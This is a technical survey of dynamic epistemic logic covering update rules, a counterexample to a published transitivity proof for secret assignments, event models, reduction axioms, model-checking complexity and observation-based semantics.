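Another rule keeps every link that leads to a world where the message is true, whatever its truth value in the world where the link starts. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, use this rule for announcements that all agents believe whether or not they are true. Applied to Bob when he receives p, the two rules give different results:

| Rule | Bob's remaining links |
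|---|---|
| Keep links between worlds that agree on p | ({p}, {p}), (∅, ∅) |
| Keep links that lead to a world where p is true | ({p}, {p}), (∅, {p}) |

Under the second rule, ∅ has lost its link to itself, so the relation is not reflexive. It is not symmetric either, because no link leads back from {p} to ∅. If the actual world were ∅, Bob would falsely believe p.

*Arrow Update Synthesis* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2018) points out that if p is true and the second rule applies to every agent, the result is the same as a public announcement of p. No link then leads from {p} to ∅, so what happens in ∅ doesn't matter. But the rule causes a problem when Ann whispers to Bob, even though her message is true, because Cath keeps her link from {p} to ∅. Bob would believe p in both worlds, so Cath would be certain that Bob believes p, even though she doesn't know p herself. Under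 the KLTS rule, she knows only that Bob knows *whether* p.

A rule can also break equivalence by keeping too many links. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada study agents who share with everyone what they know about a topic. A listener loses a link only if its two worlds differ on the topic *and* at least one of the sharing agents can tell them apart. Suppose there are two atoms, p and q, and Bob can't distinguish any of the four worlds. Ann knows whether q but not whether p, and she shares what she knows about p. Bob loses only the links between worlds that differ on both atoms, which leaves the sides of a square without its diagonals:

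```
 ∅  ———  {p}
 |        |
{q} ——— {p,q}
```

Bob now has links from {p} to ∅ and from ∅ to {q}, but none from {p} to {q}, so his relation is not transitive. As Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada note, their update preserves reflexivity but not transitivity, and they allow arbitrary accessibility relations. Transitivity fails because the update intersects Bob's relation with the union of two equivalence relations, "Ann can't tell these worlds apart" and "these worlds agree on p". This union contains every link in either relation, and it need not be an equivalence relation.

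### Adding links

Secret assignments also involve a union. Let D_p be the set of pairs of worlds that agree on every atom except possibly p. This is an equivalence relation, and each of its cells contains two worlds, Y and Y ∪ {p}, where p is false in Y. When someone else secretly sets p, an agent's relation R becomes R ∪ D_p.

This union is reflexive and symmetric because R and D_p both are. But *The Planar Modular Partition Monoid* (2018) notes that a union of transitive relations may not be transitive. In the square, for example, suppose Bob knows whether p but not whether q, so his links are the vertical sides, between worlds that differ only on q. If Ann secretly sets p, he gains the horizontal sides, between worlds that differ only on p. He now has links from {p} to ∅ and from ∅ to {q}, but none from {p} to {q}.

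The standard remedy is the transitive closure. This links X to Y whenever some path of existing links leads from X to Y, however many steps it takes. The transitive closure of R ∪ D_p is an equivalence relation:

- It is reflexive because it contains R.
- It is symmetric because a path from X to Y, walked backwards, is a path from Y to X.
- It is transitive because a path from X to Y followed by a path from Y to Z is a path from X to Z.

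The closure is also the smallest equivalence relation that contains both R and D_p. Any such relation contains every step of every path, so by transitivity it links the path's two ends.

The closure merges two of the agent's old cells if changing p leads from a world in one to a world in the other. It repeats this until changing p never leads out of a cell. In the square, Bob's two old cells merge into one cell of four worlds.

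The theorem is true when the rule for assignments includes this closure. Messages and the setter's own update intersect one equivalence relation with another, the other agents' updates take the transitive closure of a union, and guarded actions leave all relations unchanged. Every arrow from a state with equivalence relations therefore leads to another state with equivalence relations.

### Where the published rule fails

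Both published versions of the rule use a weaker closure that runs only once, so it covers paths of two steps but not longer ones. Two steps are enough for the square above because they reach the opposite corner.

They are not always enough. Suppose Bob's relation has these three cells:

> {∅, {p, q}}, {{p}}, {{q}}

He can distinguish every pair of worlds except ∅ and {p, q}. When Ann secretly changes p, he gains links between ∅ and {p} and between {q} and {p, q}. Together with his old link, they form a line:

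```
{p}  ———  ∅  ———  {p,q}  ———  {q}
      p       old         p
```

The published closure links worlds that are two steps apart, and the full closure also links the two ends:

| From | Bob's links before any closure | After the published closure | After the full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅, {p}, {p, q} | all four worlds | all four worlds |
| {p} | {p}, ∅ | {p}, ∅, {p, q} | all four worlds |
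| {q} | {q}, {p, q} | {q}, {p, q}, ∅ | all four worlds |
| {p, q} | {p, q}, ∅, {q} | all four worlds | all four worlds |

Under the published rule, Bob has links from {p} to {p, q} and from {p, q} to {q}, but none from {p} to {q}, so his relation is not transitive.

Bob can acquire these three cells through ordinary messages. Suppose the actual world is {p, q}, Ann can distinguish all four worlds, and Bob can distinguish none of them. Ann tells Bob "if p then q", which is false only in {p}, so {p} becomes a cell of its own. She then tells him "if q then p", which is false only in {q}, so {q} does too. The initial relations are all equivalence relations, but after two messages and an assignment, one of them is not.

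The missing link affects what Bob knows about his own knowledge. If Ann makes p false, the actual world is {q}. Bob's links from {q} lead to {q}, {p, q} and ∅, and "if p then q" is true in all three, so he knows it. But from {p, q} he has a link to {p}, where it is false, so in {p, q} he doesn't know it. Since he considers {p, q} possible, he doesn't know that he knows it. Positive introspection therefore fails. Since it is a theorem of EHML, Aldini and Fusco's corollary that every pool of agents gives a model of EHML also fails.

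If Ann now sets p to false again, no fact changes and D_p gives no agent a new link. But the rule also repeats the closure, which this time adds the missing link from {p} to {q} because a two-step path leads from one to the other. As a result, Bob no longer knows "if p then q".

The published proof omits this case, in which two new links occur in a row. To check transitivity, Aldini and Fusco consider only an old link from Y to Y′ followed by a new link from Y′ to Y″, and infer that the closure adds the link from Y to Y″. In the counterexample, the links from {p} to {p, q} and from {p, q} to {q} are both new. The proof in the appendix of Aldini's paper has the same gap.

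Even an old link followed by a new one can break transitivity, because the closure may have added the new link to stand for two steps, making three in total. Take three atoms, p, q and r, and suppose an agent can't distinguish {q} from ∅ or {p} from {p, r}, but can distinguish every other pair. After a secret change to p, the published closure links ∅ to {p, r} through {p}. The old link from {q} to ∅ remains, but the closure doesn't link {q} to {p, r} because no path of one or two steps connects them.

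The mistake concerns only transitivity. Aldini states his theorem separately for reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity, and the first two parts are true as published.

Allowing three steps instead of two would repair the example with two atoms, but no fixed number works for every system. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ worlds, which D_p groups into 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. Suppose the pairs are in a row, and an agent can't distinguish the second world of each pair from the first world of the next, but can distinguish all others. After a secret change to p, all the worlds lie on a single line whose ends are 2ⁿ − 1 steps apart, which is three steps for two atoms, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. A program can still compute the full closure by repeating the published operation until it adds nothing new. Each round doubles the length of the paths it covers, so ten rounds are enough for ten atoms.

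### When two steps are enough

The published closure works whenever R and D_p commute, meaning that an R-link followed by a D_p-link leads from X to Y exactly when a D_p-link followed by an R-link does.

To see why this is enough, consider any path of links from R and D_p. Two R-links in a row can be replaced by one, because R is transitive, and the same is true of D_p. So we can assume that the path alternates. If it has three or more steps, it contains a stretch like this one, or the same with R and D_p exchanged:

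1. An R-link leads from X to A, a D_p-link from A to B, and an R-link from B to Y.
2. Since R and D_p commute, the last two steps can change order. There is a world C with an R-link from A to C and a D_p-link from C to Y.
3. The R-links from X to A and from A to C combine into one R-link from X to C.
4. The path from X to Y now has two steps, by way of C.

Repeating this shortens every path to at most two steps, so a closure that covers two-step paths covers them all.

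Anagnostopoulou-Merkouri, Bailey and Cameron (2024), in *Permutation groups, partition lattices and block structures*, give this argument for any two equivalence relations on a finite set. They also prove a converse, that if every path can be replaced by an R-link followed by a D_p-link, the two relations commute. The published closure accepts either order, so it can also succeed when the relations don't commute. For example, if Ann tells Bob only "if p then q" before she changes p, his cells are {{p}} and {∅, {q}, {p, q}}. A D_p-link followed by an R-link leads from {p} through ∅ to {q}, but an R-link followed by a D_p-link does not lead from {p} to {q}. Two links are still enough to join any two of the four worlds. The published rule fails only after the second message, "if q then p".

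For any world X, let X* be the world that differs from X only on p. The relations R and D_p commute if and only if, for every R-link from X to Y, there is also an R-link to Y* from X or X*. This is because following the R-link from X to Y and then changing p leads to Y*. To reach Y* in the other order, the path must first stay at X or move to X*, and then follow an R-link. Bob's relation in the counterexample fails this condition because he has a link from ∅ to {p, q}, but no link to {q} from either ∅ or {p}.

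An agent always passes this test if its knowledge consists of the values of some set K of atoms, meaning that two worlds are indistinguishable to it exactly when they agree on every atom in K. Suppose X and Y agree on K. If p is in K, then p has the same value in both worlds, and changing it in both leaves them in agreement. If p is not in K, changing it doesn't affect the value of any atom in K. Either way, X* and Y* agree on K, so the agent has a link between them.

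The agent's new relation links two worlds exactly when they agree on every atom in K other than p, so the agent loses only the value of p. Anagnostopoulou-Merkouri and colleagues describe such relations more generally as agreement on chosen coordinates of a product. When two of these relations merge, the resulting relation requires agreement only on the coordinates that both required. Here R requires agreement on K, and D_p requires agreement on every atom except p, so the merged relation requires agreement on K without p.

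For example, take the atoms p, q and r, and suppose Bob knows the values of p and q but not of r. Each of his cells contains two worlds that differ only on r:

> {∅, {r}}, {{p}, {p, r}}, {{q}, {q, r}}, {{p, q}, {p, q, r}}

These cells contain 16 links, counting both directions and the link from each world to itself. Ann secretly changes p, and Bob gains eight links between worlds that differ only on p, such as {p} and ∅. He still has no link from {p} to {r}, but two steps lead there in either order. He can change p first, going from {p} to ∅ and then to {r}, or change r first, going from {p} to {p, r} and then to {r}. The closure adds this link and seven others like it, for a total of 32. They form two cells of four worlds:

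> {∅, {r}, {p}, {p, r}}, {{q}, {q, r}, {p, q}, {p, q, r}}

Every world in the first cell has q false and every world in the second has q true, so Bob still knows whether q is true and has lost only his knowledge of whether p is true.

None of the three worked examples in the KLTS papers is affected by the mistake. In the database query, the server sends only ⊤ and single atoms or their negations, so the application's knowledge always consists of the values of a set of atoms. In the call for proposals, the agents make no assignments. In Cluedo, the dealer makes every assignment during the deal, when the players have received at most a message about their own cards, and later assignments concern only atoms that those players know nothing about. The mistake arises with compound messages, such as "if p then q", which tell an agent how atoms are related without giving their values.

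## Describing the message itself with event models

In a KLTS, a single rule determines how a message changes agents' links. Receivers lose some of their links, while outsiders keep all of theirs. An outsider who suspects a message, or a sender who is unsure that hers arrived, would need another rule. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) developed an alternative that they had first presented in 1998. They use the same rule for every message and capture the differences between messages in how each one is described. Since agents can be as uncertain about what is happening as about the facts, an event gets its own Kripke model.

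### Events, preconditions and the product

An event model has three parts:

- a finite, non-empty set of events,
- for each agent i, a relation Sᵢ, the set of pairs of events that i cannot tell apart, and
- for each event e, a formula pre(e), the precondition, which must be true for e to occur.

Product update combines an event model with a Kripke model whose relations are Rᵢ:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true in w.
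2. Agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if i has a link from w to v and a link from e to f.
3. The atoms true in (w, e) are those true in w, unless the event changes facts, which later versions allow.

The new actual world is the pair of the actual world and the actual event. Step 2 treats an agent's uncertainty about the facts as independent of their uncertainty about the event, except that step 1 has already removed events from worlds where they could not have happened.

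van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi (2006), in *Logics of Communication and Change*, give an example with three cards, p, q and r. Alice, Bob and Carol hold one each and have seen only their own, so there are six possible deals, and each player's cells contain two. Alice now shows her card to Bob while Carol watches from the wrong side. The event model has three events, "Alice shows p", "Alice shows q" and "Alice shows r", each with the precondition that Alice holds that card. Alice and Bob can tell all three apart, and Carol can't tell any of them apart.

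Each deal allows exactly one of these events, so the product again has six worlds. Bob loses every link between different deals, because two deals in which he holds the same card differ in what Alice holds. Carol keeps all her links. If she holds r, she considers two deals possible, and Bob knows who has what in both, so she knows that he knows. The event model links "Alice shows p" and "Alice shows r" for Carol even when she can see r in her own hand, but this adds no link to the product, because she already had no link to a deal in which Alice holds r.

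Agents learn from an event because they know its precondition. In the earlier case, Ann knows whether p only if q is true, and Bob can't distinguish any of the four worlds. Under the KLTS rule, Bob learned p from Ann's message p, but not that Ann knew it. Now suppose the message is an event with the precondition K_Ann p that Bob can distinguish from every other event. Only the world {p, q} satisfies the precondition, so Bob learns p, q and that Ann knows p.

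### An e-mail that may get lost

A model can also gain worlds. In an example from Motoura (2017), in *A General Framework for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, a conference committee has accepted a paper and e-mails the author over an unreliable network. Let p be "the paper is accepted". At first there are two worlds, {p} and ∅, which the committee can tell apart and the author cannot. There are four events:

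| Event | Precondition | Author can't tell it from | Committee can't tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁: an acceptance arrives | p | only itself | e₂ |
| e₂: an acceptance gets lost | p | e₄ | e₁ |
| e₃: a rejection arrives | not-p | only itself | e₄ |
| e₄: a rejection gets lost | not-p | e₂ | e₃ |

Two events can occur in each of the two original worlds, so the product has four worlds. The actual world is ({p}, e₁). The author's only link from this world leads back to it, so he knows p. The committee also has a link from it to ({p}, e₂), where the author doesn't know p, so the committee doesn't know that he knows p.

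The pairs ({p}, e₁) and ({p}, e₂) have the same true atoms and differ only in what the author knows. A KLTS whose only atom is p cannot contain two such worlds, so it couldn't represent a sender wondering whether her message had arrived. In a product, the two worlds have different events, so the designer doesn't need an extra atom for "the e-mail arrived".

### Why the product preserves S5

If every Rᵢ and every Sᵢ is an equivalence relation, then so is every relation in the product. The product links two pairs for agent i exactly when Rᵢ links their worlds and Sᵢ links their events. Each condition defines an equivalence relation on pairs, because it inherits reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity from Rᵢ or Sᵢ, and the intersection of two equivalence relations is an equivalence relation. Removing the pairs whose event can't occur leaves an equivalence relation on the pairs that remain. The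 rule never takes a union, so it doesn't need the kind of closure step that went wrong for secret assignments.

Baltag and colleagues show that applying two event models in a row has the same effect as applying a single one, whose events are pairs (e, f). The precondition of (e, f) is that e can occur and that f can occur after it. If both event models are S5, so is the combined one.

An event without a link to itself breaks reflexivity wherever it can occur. Baltag and colleagues illustrate this with three children, two dirty and one clean, who all know that at least one of them is dirty. While the clean child sleeps, the other two tell each other that they don't know whether they are dirty, and both infer that they are. The event model contains two events, this exchange and "nothing happens". Because the sleeper doesn't suspect anything, her only link from the exchange leads to "nothing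 happens".

There are seven worlds before the exchange, five of which satisfy its precondition, so the product has 5 + 7 = 12 worlds. The sleeper's links from the actual world all lead to worlds where no exchange happened, so she wakes up falsely believing that the other two still don't know whether they are dirty. If they then say aloud that they do know, the announcement deletes every world she considered possible. She has no links left and believes every statement, including contradictions. Product update can therefore turn S5 knowledge into KD45 belief, and a further update can make that belief inconsistent.

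A failure of symmetry or transitivity in an event model carries over to the product model only if the events involved can occur in suitably linked worlds.

### Rewriting the future as the present

For an event e, the formula [e]φ means that if e can occur now, φ will be true after it. Baltag and colleagues give axioms that push the event operator inwards until it disappears:

| Formula | Equivalent formula |
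|---|---|
| [e]p | pre(e) → p |
| [e]¬φ | pre(e) → ¬[e]φ |
| [e](φ ∧ ψ) | [e]φ ∧ [e]ψ |
| [e]Kᵢφ | pre(e) → the conjunction of Kᵢ[f]φ for every event f that i can't tell from e |

The axiom for knowledge follows from the definition of the product. If e can occur in w, agent i knows φ in (w, e) when φ is true in every pair (v, f) that i can't tell from (w, e). These are the pairs where i has links from w to v and from e to f, and f can occur in v. So for every event f that i can't tell from e, "φ will be true after f" must already hold in every world that i can't tell from w, which is what the conjunction on the right states.

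The right-hand side of the axiom puts an event operator inside a knowledge operator, which EHML does not allow. Here an agent can know what an event would bring about, and the axiom reduces knowledge after an event to this kind of knowledge beforehand. Van Benthem and colleagues describe the version for public announcements as a form of perfect recall, which matters more once links come from records of what agents have observed.

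As an example, take the e-mail that arrives. Will the committee know that the author knows p? Write C for the committee and A for the author. The committee can't tell e₁ from e₂, so the axiom for knowledge gives

> [e₁]K_C K_A p ↔ (p → (K_C[e₁]K_A p ∧ K_C[e₂]K_A p))

The two inner formulas can now be reduced separately:

1. The author can tell e₁ from everything else, so [e₁]K_A p is equivalent to p → K_A[e₁]p. Since [e₁]p is p → p, which is always true, so is the whole formula.
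2. The author can't tell e₂ from e₄, so [e₂]K_A p is equivalent to p → (K_A[e₂]p ∧ K_A[e₄]p). Here [e₂]p is always true, and [e₄]p is ¬p → p, which is equivalent to p. What remains is p → K_A p.

Substituting both results gives

> [e₁]K_C K_A p ↔ (p → K_C(p → K_A p))

The right-hand side contains no events, and it is false in the starting model because the committee knows p and the author doesn't. The committee will know that the author has heard the news only if it already knows that he would know it anyway.

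Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022) prove in *Logics for Epistemic Actions* that the rewriting stops, even though the axiom for knowledge produces a longer formula. They order formulas so that each rewriting step produces a lower one. Every formula without common knowledge is therefore equivalent to one without events, so adding these axioms to a complete proof system for epistemic logic makes it complete for event models.

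### Common knowledge after an event

Common knowledge has no such axiom, and an example with a public announcement shows why. Baltag and colleagues arrange worlds in a ring where the links between neighbours alternate between two agents, so each agent's relation is an equivalence relation. The atom p is false in two of the worlds, and q is true in just one. Chains of links join all the worlds, so any statement that is common knowledge in one world is common knowledge in all of them. Announcing p deletes the two worlds where p is false and breaks the ring into two arcs. Not-q is now common knowledge on the arc without the q-world, but not on the other.

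Before the announcement, a formula without events can distinguish a world on one arc from a world on the other only if evaluating it, by following the ring one link at a time, reaches one of the three special worlds. For any given formula, a large enough ring puts those special worlds too far away to reach. No such formula can therefore express "after p is announced, not-q is common knowledge".

van Benthem and colleagues restore the reduction by starting from a richer language. For public announcements, it is enough to add relativised common knowledge, which requires ψ to hold at the end of every chain that runs only through φ-worlds. Such a chain is one that survives the announcement of φ. For event models in general, they use propositional dynamic logic, originally a logic of programs, whose formulas can describe chains by which agents' links occur in them and which statements hold along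 the way. A chain in the product consists of a chain of worlds and a matching chain of events. There are only finitely many events, so an expression in this language can describe all the matching chains, much as a regular expression can describe all the inputs that a finite automaton accepts. Adding event models to the language then adds no expressive power.

No complete axiom system exists once formulas can express "after any number of repetitions" of an event, even if the only events are public announcements. This follows from a theorem of Miller and Moss reported by Baltag and colleagues.

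### E-mails with cc and bcc

Van Benthem and colleagues use a round of e-mails with cc and bcc lines as an example of communication whose effects are hard to work out by hand. They model a cc to a group as two events, the message φ and silence, and assume that e-mails arrive and are read at once. The recipients know which event occurred. Everyone else is certain that the event was silence, so the result is KD45 belief.

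The reduced formula for common belief after a cc has two parts, one for chains of links that stay at the message and one for chains that leave it. A chain that starts at the message stays there as long as its links belong to recipients. The first link of a non-recipient leads to silence, and no link leads back from there.

In a variant that van Benthem and colleagues call a group message, outsiders can't tell the message from silence, whichever of the two occurs. This event model is S5, so the result is knowledge. The reduction is much longer, because a chain can now pass back and forth between the two events. They derived these axioms by computer, and they recommend reasoning with the event models instead of the reduced formulas.

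A bcc needs a third event. Suppose a sender writes to an open recipient, with a blind copy to someone else, and nobody else suspects anything. Each entry in the table is the event that an agent considers to be the actual one:

| Actual event | Sender | Open recipient | Blind recipient | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message with blind copy | with copy | without copy | with copy | silence |
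| Message without blind copy | without copy | without copy | silence | silence |
| Silence | silence | silence | silence | silence |

Suppose the message is an atom p, and the open recipient knew beforehand that the blind recipient did not know p. After the message with the blind copy, both recipients know p, but the open recipient is wrongly certain that the blind recipient still doesn't, even though every message was true. The blind recipient knows that the open recipient is mistaken. A more suspicious open recipient would have links from each version of the message to both versions, which changes two entries in the table but not the update rule.

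### What only private announcements can express

Baltag and colleagues also prove that a language with private announcements can express something that a language with public ones can't. This holds only if both languages include common knowledge, because otherwise the reduction axioms would eliminate both kinds of announcement.

The proof compares two models with agents A and B. In both, p is true everywhere except in the world b, and a chain of A's links leads from c₁ to cₙ. B's only link leads from cₙ to b. The models differ in a single link of A's, from a to c₁:

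```
Model 1:  a            c1 ——A—→ c2 ——A—→ … ——A—→ cn ——B—→ b
Model 2:  a  ——A—→  c1 ——A—→ c2 ——A—→ … ——A—→ cn ——B—→ b
```

The diagram leaves out links that A has in both models: from every world to itself, from every other world to b, and from b to c₁.

Now someone privately tells A that p, and B is certain that nothing happened. A's links from p-worlds to b disappear, but B's link from cₙ to b remains. In Model 2, A's links still lead from a along the chain to cₙ, where B considers not-p possible. In Model 1, A's only remaining link from a leads back to a. So at a, the formula "after p is privately announced to A, a chain of A's links leads to a world where B considers not-p possible" is true in Model 2 and false in Model 1.

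A public announcement of p can't reveal this difference, because it deletes b along with B's link. If b stays, A's links lead through it to the whole chain in both models, so following any number of links doesn't help either. Other public announcements either leave the chain intact or cut off its end, and after a cut the worlds before it all look alike. A formula that follows one link at a time would have to be as deep as the chain is long, and for any formula there is a chain longer than its depth. Putting chains of every length into one model extends the result to infinite sets of formulas.

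The theorem has limited bearing on knowledge because A's relation links a to b but not b to a, so it isn't an equivalence relation. The proof leaves open whether private announcements add expressive power when all the relations in the starting model must be S5.

### How models grow and what checking costs

If a model has m worlds and an event model has k events, their product has up to m × k worlds, and t such updates can produce m × kᵗ. In the example of the unreliable network, every e-mail doubles the model. After ten e-mails about the same paper there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 worlds, one for each verdict and each record of which e-mails arrived. Only the verdict and whether at least one e-mail has arrived matter, so a bisimilar model with four worlds satisfies the same formulas. A program can keep the model much smaller by merging bisimilar worlds after each update.

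Merging doesn't always help. de Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, study how hard it is to decide whether a formula with events is true in a given world when all models are S5:

| Number of agents | Can events change facts? | Events that may be the actual one | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | One | Polynomial time |
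| One | Yes | One | Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
| One | Yes or no | Several | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | Yes or no | One or several | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most researchers doubt that any polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. A Δ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could instantly check whether propositional formulas are satisfiable.

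The single-agent case is easy because only one cell of the agent's equivalence relation matters, and any two worlds in that cell with the same true atoms are bisimilar. If events don't change facts, merging these worlds keeps the model from growing beyond its original size. With two agents, worlds with the same facts can differ in what the agents know about each other, so they can't always be merged.

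The problem is hard even without elaborate deceptions. De Haan and van de Pol prove that it is still PSPACE-hard with two agents, three atoms and only semi-private announcements, in which outsiders know that the receivers have learned the answer to a question but don't learn the answer themselves. So although S5 guarantees that the result is knowledge, that knowledge can still be hard to compute. The problem takes polynomial time when the only events are public announcements, which can only shrink a model.

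### Changing the links and leaving the worlds alone

Other updates keep the set of worlds fixed, as a KLTS does, so the model doesn't grow. In an arrow update, a designer specifies which of each agent's links to keep by giving one condition on the world where a link starts and another on the world where it ends. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bill watches Anne open an envelope containing the truth about p. Anne keeps her links from p-worlds to p-worlds and from not-p-worlds to not-p-worlds, and Bill keeps all of his. The KLTS rule has exactly these effects on the links of a receiver (Anne) and an outsider (Bill).

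An arrow update preserves an agent's equivalence relation if the conditions for that agent also describe an equivalence relation, such as "both worlds agree on p", because the new relation is the intersection of the two. Other conditions may not preserve it, as with the earlier rule that keeps only links into p-worlds. A plain arrow update also can't represent the e-mail that may get lost, because it can't split {p} into two worlds.

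Arrow update models remove this limit by allowing several outcomes that agents may be unable to tell apart, as in an event model. Some are exponentially smaller than the corresponding event model. Arrow update models also allow what van Ditmarsch and colleagues call synthesis, which means constructing, for any goal formula, a single arrow update model that achieves the goal in every situation where some arrow update model could. Public announcements don't allow this, because the same goal may require different announcements in different situations.

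In *A Logic for Global and Local Announcements*, Belardinelli, van Ditmarsch and van der Hoek (2017) make the update depend on the actual world. For each receiver, a local announcement of ψ splits only the cell containing the actual world, separating the worlds where ψ is true from those where it is false. A global announcement to a group does the same to every cell reachable from the actual world by a chain of the group's links. Both preserve S5, because splitting cells of a partition gives another partition.

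Local announcements suit the case where the father tells each muddy child separately that at least one of them is muddy. If only the red child is muddy, she sees two clean faces and so learns that she is the muddy one. But for all the blue child knows, red considers it possible that blue considers it possible that nobody is muddy, so the father's statement doesn't become common knowledge.

The drawback is that bisimilar models can behave differently. Suppose a sender tells a receiver the value of a bit while an eavesdropper knows that they are communicating but can't read the message. In a model with two worlds, the receiver's single cell splits, and the eavesdropper knows that the receiver has learned the bit. Belardinelli and colleagues add duplicate worlds that the receiver can tell from the originals and the eavesdropper can't. The new model is bisimilar to the old one, but the announcement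 splits only the receiver's actual cell, so the eavesdropper can't rule out a duplicate world in which the receiver has learned nothing.

Belardinelli and colleagues interpret the duplicates as the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the receiver's behavior, such as whether the receiver is paying attention. Event models can't produce this effect, since van Benthem and colleagues prove that bisimilar models remain bisimilar after any event. The designer has to include "the receiver listens" and "the receiver doesn't listen" as separate events, which takes more work but makes the assumption explicit.

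### Event models in processes and transition systems

An event model describes one step, and a protocol also needs a program that determines which steps can occur. Ufferman, Góngora and Hernández-Quiroz, in *A Complete Proof System for a Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, take these programs from the pi-calculus, a process algebra in which processes can send each other channel names. In their version, agents can also send formulas. Each private message φ becomes a two-event model like that of a cc, with the precondition that the sender knows φ. A formula about a finite process reduces to formulas about the process's possible first steps, and the axioms above then remove the events one by one.

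The approach resembles the programs of a KLTS, but outsiders are certain that nothing was sent, so Ufferman and colleagues read "knows" as "believes". A receiver also learns less, because the precondition guarantees only that the sender believes φ. As long as the sender's relation is reflexive, this belief implies φ, but an earlier private message may have left the sender with a false belief. The receiver then learns what the sender believes but can't always conclude that it is true.

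Motoura's model transition systems include all the updates from the start, in a structure with two layers. The inner layer consists of ordinary Kripke models, and the outer layer consists of labelled arrows from each model to the models that result from updating it. Public announcements and event models are special cases, and axioms correspond to properties of the arrows, such as having at most one outcome or leaving the facts unchanged. A KLTS also has two layers, but its arrows connect whole states. Motoura's arrows start from a model together with one of its worlds, so "after this event, φ" is either true or false at each world an agent considers possible, and agents can know it.

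## Deriving indistinguishability from what each agent has observed

A third approach keeps a record of what each agent has seen or stored. An agent can't tell two moments apart if and only if its record is the same in both. This approach therefore doesn't need the rule that a KLTS and an event model both use to turn an agent's old links into new ones.

### Runs and local states

The standard structure of this kind is the interpreted system. Wang (2010), in *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics*, traces it to Parikh and Ramanujam in 1985 and, independently, to Halpern and Moses. An interpreted system has four parts:

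- a set of local states for each agent, where a local state is all the information the agent has at one moment,
- a set of global states, each made up of one local state per agent and a state of the environment,
- a set of runs, where a run r gives the global state r(m) at each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and
- a valuation, which lists the atoms true in each global state.

A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. Agent i can't distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m′) if and only if i has the same local state in r(m) and r′(m′). As before, i knows whatever is true at every point it can't distinguish from the current one.

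An agent cannot distinguish two points exactly when it has the same local state at both. This is an equivalence relation because having the same local state is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. That holds whatever messages the agents send and whatever facts they change, so the relation needs no separate closure step. Because the relation is defined over all points of all runs from the start, its equivalence classes stay fixed as the agent moves between them during a run.

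van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan (2011), in *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics*, describe such a relation as grounded, because it has a direct interpretation in terms of what the agent has in its local state. How much this explains depends on where the local states come from. Given any equivalence relation, a designer can simply declare that an agent's local state at a point is the cell containing that point, and the definition then gives back the same relation.

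A local state also need not record the agent's earlier observations. Suppose Bob's program stores only the latest message. Ann sends him p and then a test message, "ping". His local state is now "ping", and it would be the same if she had first sent not-p, so he no longer knows p. His relation is still an equivalence relation, and he still knows exactly what he knows and doesn't know. An agent can satisfy S5 at every moment and still forget things from one moment to the next.

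### Trees of events

The points of an epistemic temporal model are histories, which are finite sequences of events that record everything that has happened so far. Whenever the model contains a history, it also contains every initial segment of it, so the histories form a tree, or several trees if there are several starting worlds. The general definition allows each agent to have any relation between histories, but a designer can derive the relation by specifying what the agent observes when each event happens. Two histories are then indistinguishable to an agent if it makes the same sequence of observations in both.

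Every history has both indistinguishability links to other histories and arrows to its continuations, so knowledge and action operators can be nested inside each other. Unlike EHML, the language Wang describes can express that Ann knows that Bob will know p once she tells him.

In Knight and colleagues' framework, histories contain states as well as actions. Two histories are indistinguishable to an agent if they contain the same actions in the same order and, at every position, the agent can't distinguish the state in one from the state in the other. Agents can therefore use the history to work out the state. Suppose Bob can't tell state s from state t, and action a is possible only in s. When a happens, Bob knows that the system was in s. He still knows this later, because every history he then considers possible also passed through s.

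All agents see every action, so a designer who wants to hide what Ann tells Bob must use the same action name, "tell", whether p is true or false. The designer must also let Bob, but not Cath, distinguish the two resulting states. Cath still always notices that Ann has told Bob something.

### Visibility ranges and public appearances

An agent may miss an event or see only part of it. *Operational and Epistemic Approaches to Protocol Analysis* (Dechesne, Mousavi and Orzan, 2007) presents a process algebra in which a designer can specify either case. Actions have the form (J)a, where J is the visibility range, the set of agents who see that a has happened. Everyone else sees ρ(a), the public appearance of a, or nothing if ρ(a) is τ.

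A state consists of the program left to run and the history so far. Without the history, the model would lose information that agents have. For example, if a program performs either a or b and then continues as P, P remains in both cases, but an agent who saw the first step knows whether it was a or b.

To compare two histories for agent i, the rules go through them one action at a time:

1. If i is in the visibility range of both actions, they must be the same action.
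2. If i is in neither range, they must have the same public appearance.
3. If i is in the range of only one, that action must be the same as the public appearance of the other.
4. If i is outside the range of an action whose public appearance is τ, the comparison skips it.

Equivalently, one can list what i sees at each step, leave out the steps where i sees nothing, and check whether the two sequences are equal. Dechesne and colleagues have to prove that their relation is an equivalence relation, because they deliberately leave out general rules for symmetry and transitivity. Dechesne and Mousavi, in *Interpreted systems semantics for process algebra with identity annotations*, later made these sequences the agents' local states, so the relation is an equivalence relation by definition. They also prove that the two versions match.

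An agent considers only histories that the program can produce, so it can draw conclusions from the protocol. In an example from the 2007 paper, one agent performs a, b or c, and an observer sees only that the agent has chosen one of them. The program ends after b or c, but after a both agents see a further action d. When the observer sees d, she therefore knows that the choice was a. In a KLTS, by contrast, agents learn nothing from seeing a guarded action.

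### Ann's message to Bob

In this process algebra, the basic facts are that certain actions have happened. To represent p, let the program begin with one of two actions, "yes" or "no", and let p mean that "yes" has happened. Only Ann sees which it was, and the others see "draw". Ann then tells Bob the answer, and both of them see this second action:

```
(Ann)yes ; (Ann, Bob)tell-yes   +   (Ann)no ; (Ann, Bob)tell-no
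```

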